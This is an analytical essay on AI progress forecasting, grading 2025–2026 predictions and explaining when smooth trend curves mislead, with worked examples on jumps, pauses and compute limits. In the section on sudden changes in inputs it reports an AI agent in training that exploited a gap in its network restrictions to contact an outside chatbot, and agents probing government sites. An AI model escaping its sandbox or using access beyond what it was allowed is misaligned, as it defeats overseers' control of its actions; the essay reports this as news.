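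Naam's argument applies less to the November forecast than to *AI 2027*, because the November forecast relies more on estimates of how much AI speeds up research than on time horizons. One weakness of those estimates is that many come from employees judging how much AI helps them. Naam's strongest evidence against fast timelines is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October. Another year of growth that slow would be hard to reconcile with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

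### Forecasts for 2025

No arrival date from these methods has yet proved correct, because the milestones haven't arrived. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computation to predict human-level AI by 2010, and he later changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict it for the late 2020s, which is still possible. For now, we have to judge accuracy by forecasts of smaller steps.

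Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The table's starting scores include OpenAI's o3. The last column compares the actual and forecast gains in log-odds, the scale behind the ECI.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
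| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

The median forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. On RE-Bench, METR's suite of machine learning research tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

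These forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. They were about as accurate on the questions for 2025 as those who expected this later, so accuracy over one year is little help in deciding whose arrival date to trust. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

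*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded in a different way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind.

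The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model, but 66% of the pace on the graph the project had shared, which contained an error. The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

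Forecasters can also turn a pace into a date. The scenario has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75%, after 31 months, in November 2027. But the scenario assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development. If that effect is weaker than assumed, the pace relative to the scenario will fall over time, and a percentage measured in the first year won't reflect that decline.

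### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra's January forecast for 2026 looked too low within weeks. The longest 50% horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra now guesses that the horizon will exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and gives about a 10% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by then. METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its chart can't confirm the new guess.

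Other forecasters also underestimated progress, on a wider range of questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

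| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
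| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, median) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's prediction of six hours for time horizons was closer. He may have been too optimistic in predicting that leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

He attributes his errors largely to hedging between two trends. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between them. Cotra hedged in much the same way. Kokotajlo, too, wrote in December 2025 that a slowdown within two years was more likely than not, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. Hedging was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued.

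Many of these failures come from the same change of slope, so they shouldn't all be treated as separate evidence that forecasters are biased. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasts would have been too fast. Still, progress had outpaced forecasts before. Open Philanthropy had found that entrants in an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks, and Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models had surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023.

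The forecasts were more accurate about the economy as a whole than about AI's abilities, which arrived earlier than most forecasters expected. Most people, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the economic changes that would make AI transformative have not come early.

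## Under what conditions does a smooth curve mislead?

A curve fitted to past progress describes that progress but doesn't explain what sustained it. Extending the curve assumes the trend will continue, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Smooth forecasts tend to fail in a few situations, which a forecaster can often recognise beforehand.

### Measures that start from zero

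In August 2026, AI had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and in September it solved one. A straight line fitted to the record up to August stays at zero, and nobody can fit an exponential to that record because zero has no logarithm.

AI Impacts observes that the first example of a new technology often starts well above zero. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, although nobody had built narrower ones before it. Its remedy is to track a broader measure. This would have helped in mathematics, where the best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in the nine months before September. Forecasters could tell from the rise that something was coming, but not when, because nobody knew which FrontierMath score corresponded to solving a Millennium problem.

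### Milestones that need every component

Suppose that automating AI research takes four skills, each at level 100 or above, and that all four improve in perfectly straight lines.

| Skill | Level today | Points a year | Reaches 100 | Level in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 95 | 20 | after 3 months | 255 |
| Designing experiments | 70 | 10 | year 3 | 150 |
| Judging results | 60 | 8 | year 5 | 124 |
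| Choosing problems | 60 | 5 | year 8 | 100 |

The average of the four is 71 today and rises by about 11 points a year, so it reaches 100 in 2.7 years. But the milestone doesn't arrive until year 8, when the last skill reaches the required level. A forecaster who tracked the average would predict the milestone more than five years too early, even with perfect measurements. The milestone also arrives abruptly, since every project needs a person until year 8 and none does afterwards. By then, AI writes code far better than the milestone requires.

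AI Impacts calls this the argument from uneven skills. It replies that machines rarely have to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. The group concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, since a computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely doesn't help a human driver. In research, people can supply the missing judgement, so much of the benefit should come before year 8. Output then grows more gradually, but people don't become unnecessary any sooner.

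A smooth curve can mislead when transformative AI depends on subproblems that can't substitute for one another, because the slowest one then determines the arrival date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that overall jumps are rare because averaging smooths progress made up of many separate advances, but this argument applies only to subproblems that can substitute for one another.

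Inputs can behave in the same way. An online calculator from Stanford assumes that the supply of computing power grows only as fast as its slowest-growing ingredient. It uses growth rates of 45% a year for chip production and 15% for energy, so computing power could grow by only 15% a year. That limit is too strict if energy is still plentiful. If there were four times as much energy as the chips needed, computing power could grow at 45% a year for six years before its growth dropped suddenly to 15%. A forecaster could not predict the drop from those six years of growth alone, but could see it coming by tracking energy separately.

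### An insight that replaces the current approach

A capability curve tracks the methods developers are using now. If a different method would work much better, the distance left on the old curve doesn't determine when somebody will find it, just as the record of chemical explosives didn't show when nuclear weapons would arrive. If there were a 3% chance of finding the new method each year, the chance of finding it within ten years would be 26%, whether the old method was 5 points from the milestone or 50.

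Some people expect such an insight because intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts says their reasons include how quickly intelligence evolved and the possibility that the thinking needed for Go is most of what other intellectual work needs. The group replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It adds that deep learning may already be the algorithm, in which case the remaining progress would mostly need more hardware, which would usually make it continuous.

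The reply is good evidence against expecting a century's worth of progress at once, but weaker evidence against an insight worth two or three years of AI progress, because the historical study was too coarse to count jumps that small. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that researchers pick the easiest improvements first, so a decisive insight becomes harder to find as a field matures. That seems right for the approach most researchers are working on, but much less so for one that few have tried.

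### Sudden changes in inputs

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. An AI agent in training had found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. In the first, the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

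Eleven days of progress at 14 ECI points a year is 0.4 points. Individual records are up to 2.2 points from the trend line, so nobody could see a pause of that length on the chart, and other developers could go on setting records during it. The delay to OpenAI itself may have been longer than the pause, since *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that the company decided to start a new training run rather than resume the affected one.

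The new safeguards also require extra computation for as long as they are in use. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. Computing power is growing fourfold a year, so seven weeks of growth make up for that increase. The extra computation therefore lowers the curve slightly without changing its later rate of growth.

A longer pause would matter more, but it still wouldn't simply move the whole curve to the right. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a company whose computing power goes on growing while its research is stopped. If research capacity grows as e^(γt), then a pause of length δ starting today loses e^(γδ) − 1 units of research. A milestone that the company would have reached at time T now arrives at T′, where

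e^(γT′) = e^(γT) + e^(γδ) − 1.

Suppose a company pauses AI development for three months while its computing capacity continues to triple every year. A milestone due at the start of the pause arrives three months late, one due a year later is delayed by about five weeks, and one due two years later by only eleven days. The delay shrinks because the company resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped, so it moves between milestones faster than it would have without the pause. If the pause also stopped the growth in computing capacity, every milestone would be three months late. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a pause covers as well as how long it lasts.

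Laws and shortages can change inputs too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that a new round of US export controls effectively closed the Chinese market to American AI chips. Meanwhile, American designers increased production of chips that need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, and in the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the supply of that memory. The three main suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Other industries are also competing for memory. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* describes a June 2026 appeal to the US government from groups representing carmakers, retailers, medical device makers and others. Unlike one company's pause, a shortage like this affects every developer at once, so it can bend the curve for the whole field.

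### A ceiling on computing power

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalled the forecast the month before that date, which has now passed. The curve had fitted the past well, but the forecast failed because the conditions behind the curve didn't last.

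AI's computing power faces less dramatic limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger investments take longer to turn into working chips. A company can rent a few chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

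There is little sign of that slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's forecast for its data centres implies growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year through 2027, compared with threefold before. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

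Another source of growth may run out sooner. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and it expects the largest models to reach that limit around 2027. If training computation had been growing fourfold a year, it would grow about 2.9-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers added chips faster.

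Physical limits seem to be further off. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined power, chip manufacturing, data, and the unavoidable delays within a training run. Power is likely to run short first and chips second, but the paper still concludes that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be possible by 2030. That is 200 times the estimate of 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos Preview. At the present pace of fourfold growth a year, starting from April 2026, developers would reach that size in early 2030 and meet these limits at about the same time.

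Slower growth in computing power could delay AI by several years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that computing power also limits the search for better algorithms, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves that of the time horizon. The paper combines this assumption with OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

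The dates are already outdated because they assume that the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from about 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach one working month in spring 2027, before the slowdown starts. The slowdown could still delay later milestones. The proportionality is also in doubt, since METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, so it can't be used to argue against one.

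### Systems the public can't see

Developers use their best models internally before they release them, and some they never release. If the delay between the two is constant, the public curve has the right slope and is merely late. If the delay changes, the slope is wrong:

public rate = true rate × (1 − change in the delay, in years per year).

Suppose the delay before a model's release grows from two months to six over a year. The public record then shows only eight months of progress in twelve, and a steady trend appears to slow by a third. If the delay shrinks from six months to two, the same trend appears to speed up by a third. When a company releases a model after holding it back for longer than usual, the delay shrinks all at once and the public sees a jump.

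Such delays now depend partly on governments and safety tests. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer's access. In August, OpenAI held back much of the work on its next model, Astra, because the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

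Companies may also use their models on a scale that public tests don't cover. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem that AI solved in September. A chart of single models attempting benchmark tasks doesn't measure what a team of that size can do.

### Is a jump likely near human level?

AI Impacts collected eleven arguments that progress is especially likely to jump around the arrival of AGI. It finds none of them convincing, but considers the question open.

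The most intuitive argument is Yudkowsky's, which is based on the small biological distance between humans and other apes. AI Impacts gives the same reply as Christiano, that evolution wasn't selecting for what humans do well, but also questions whether individual intelligence explains our success. Language lets people share discoveries, and a group that accumulates knowledge may achieve far more than its members' brains would suggest. If this is the main reason for our success, the gap between humans and apes doesn't show that a slightly better brain is vastly more capable. But AI systems can also share what they learn, so a sudden improvement in how they cooperate could still matter.

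A related argument is that if a somewhat larger brain made humans much more capable than chimpanzees, somewhat more hardware might do the same for AI. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. They now are, which supports the reply, but the change could still feel abrupt. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and at fourfold growth a year, training computation triples in under ten months.

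Other arguments for a jump start from the fact that software is easy to copy, so a developer that has trained one AGI could run a huge number of them. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because those computers already have an audio player. This reply is sound if the previous AI could do nearly the same work, but not if it lacked one essential skill, because then each copy needed a person and the number of people limited the number of useful copies. Uneven skills and easy copying are therefore more worrying together than separately, but AI Impacts discusses them one at a time.

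If the group's reply about thresholds is right, economic measures should be smoother than technical ones, which is awkward for forecasters because most AI forecasts rely on technical measures. Suppose guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive. Value for money wouldn't jump, though bullet speed might. This reasoning requires manufacturers to know about the threshold in advance.

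Competition with humans might create a threshold, since an AI slightly worse than a worker earns nothing and one slightly better takes the job. AI Impacts answers that AI would overtake people gradually, because people differ widely in skill and jobs contain many tasks. This argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but less so for a milestone that depends on a few people, such as surpassing the best researchers at one company.

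AI Impacts dismissed the intelligence explosion partly because feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate. It said it would reconsider if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Researchers have since built such models, and some do predict it, but the estimates of r are too uncertain to settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

### Alternatives to a single smooth curve

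A piecewise trend is the natural choice when a forecaster can say which input will change and roughly when. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, forecast fast growth until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. If the timing is unknown, a model with random jumps is better. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models the feedback between AI and AI research this way. It replaces smooth growth with separate improvements at random times, which produces a distribution of arrival dates.

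Jumps can change a forecast, as in a simple case where a milestone is 5 units of progress away. Progress rises steadily by 1 unit a year, and jumps of 3 units arrive at random with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. Total progress after t years is therefore t + 3N, where N is the number of jumps so far. Without jumps, progress reaches the milestone after 5 years.

| Arrival | What has to happen | Chance |
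|---|---|---|
| Before year 2 | Two jumps | 2% |
| At year 2 | One jump by then, and drift covers the other 2 units | 16% |
| Between years 2 and 5 | The first jump comes in this period and completes the distance | 21% |
| At year 5 | No jump | 61% |

The chance of arrival by year 2 is the chance of at least one jump by then, 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The chance of arrival before year 5 is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Year 5 is still the median, so the smooth model gives a good central date but omits a large risk of early arrival. With a hazard rate of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the two chances would be 4% and 10%.

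These jumps are added to a drift of 1 a year. If the forecaster got that 1 by averaging over a long record that already included jumps, then jumps account for 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of it, and the drift between jumps is only 0.7 a year. The chance of arrival by year 2 then falls to 2%, while the chance of arrival before year 5 stays at 39%. The median arrival time is 6.9 years, and if no jump occurs, the milestone arrives after 7.1 years. Allowing for jumps can therefore make a forecast earlier or later, depending on whether the fitted rate already includes them.

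A short record can't show which case applies. Even with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, there is a 67% chance of seeing no jump in four years. This model contains only upward jumps, so setbacks need separate treatment.

For a milestone that depends on an unknown insight, a hazard rate alone may be enough. Often, though, a forecaster doesn't know which kind of model is right and should weight each one. Suppose the smooth model, which predicts arrival in year 5, gets a weight of 60%, and a model with a hazard rate of 5% a year gets 40%. The chance of arrival by the end of year 5 is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 22%, or 69%. The forecaster should combine the probabilities rather than the dates. The hazard model's median is about 14 years, and averaging it with year 5 gives between nine and ten years, which matches neither model's estimate.

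The weights should also change with the evidence. With some allowance for error, the smooth model might give an 80% chance of arrival by year 6. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the smooth model's weight falls from 60% to 29%. The expected wait grows sharply, because most of the weight is now on a model in which the milestone gets no closer from year to year.

### Checks before trusting a fitted curve

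Most of these checks need only a spreadsheet, and a forecaster should choose the pass marks before seeing the results.

1. Remove as many years from the end of the record as the forecast looks ahead, refit the curve and compare it with what happened. If the record is too short for this, the forecast is relying on an untested assumption.
2. Plot capability against computing power and spending as well as against time. If the trend comes from growth in inputs, find out how far ahead companies have ordered chips and secured power, and treat anything beyond that as a separate forecast.
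3. List the components that the milestone requires and date each one separately. If the last of them has no measure, as with choosing good research problems, the curve can give only an earliest date.
4. Where companies disclose it, plot each model at the date when staff began using it, and see whether the slope changes.
5. Add a two-year jump, then a one-year pause, and see whether any decision that depends on the forecast would change. If none would, the smooth curve is good enough for the purpose.
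6. Decide in advance what would count against the curve. For the ECI trend, a record 7 points below the line would be half a year behind, more than three times the largest gap among the thirteen records used to fit it.
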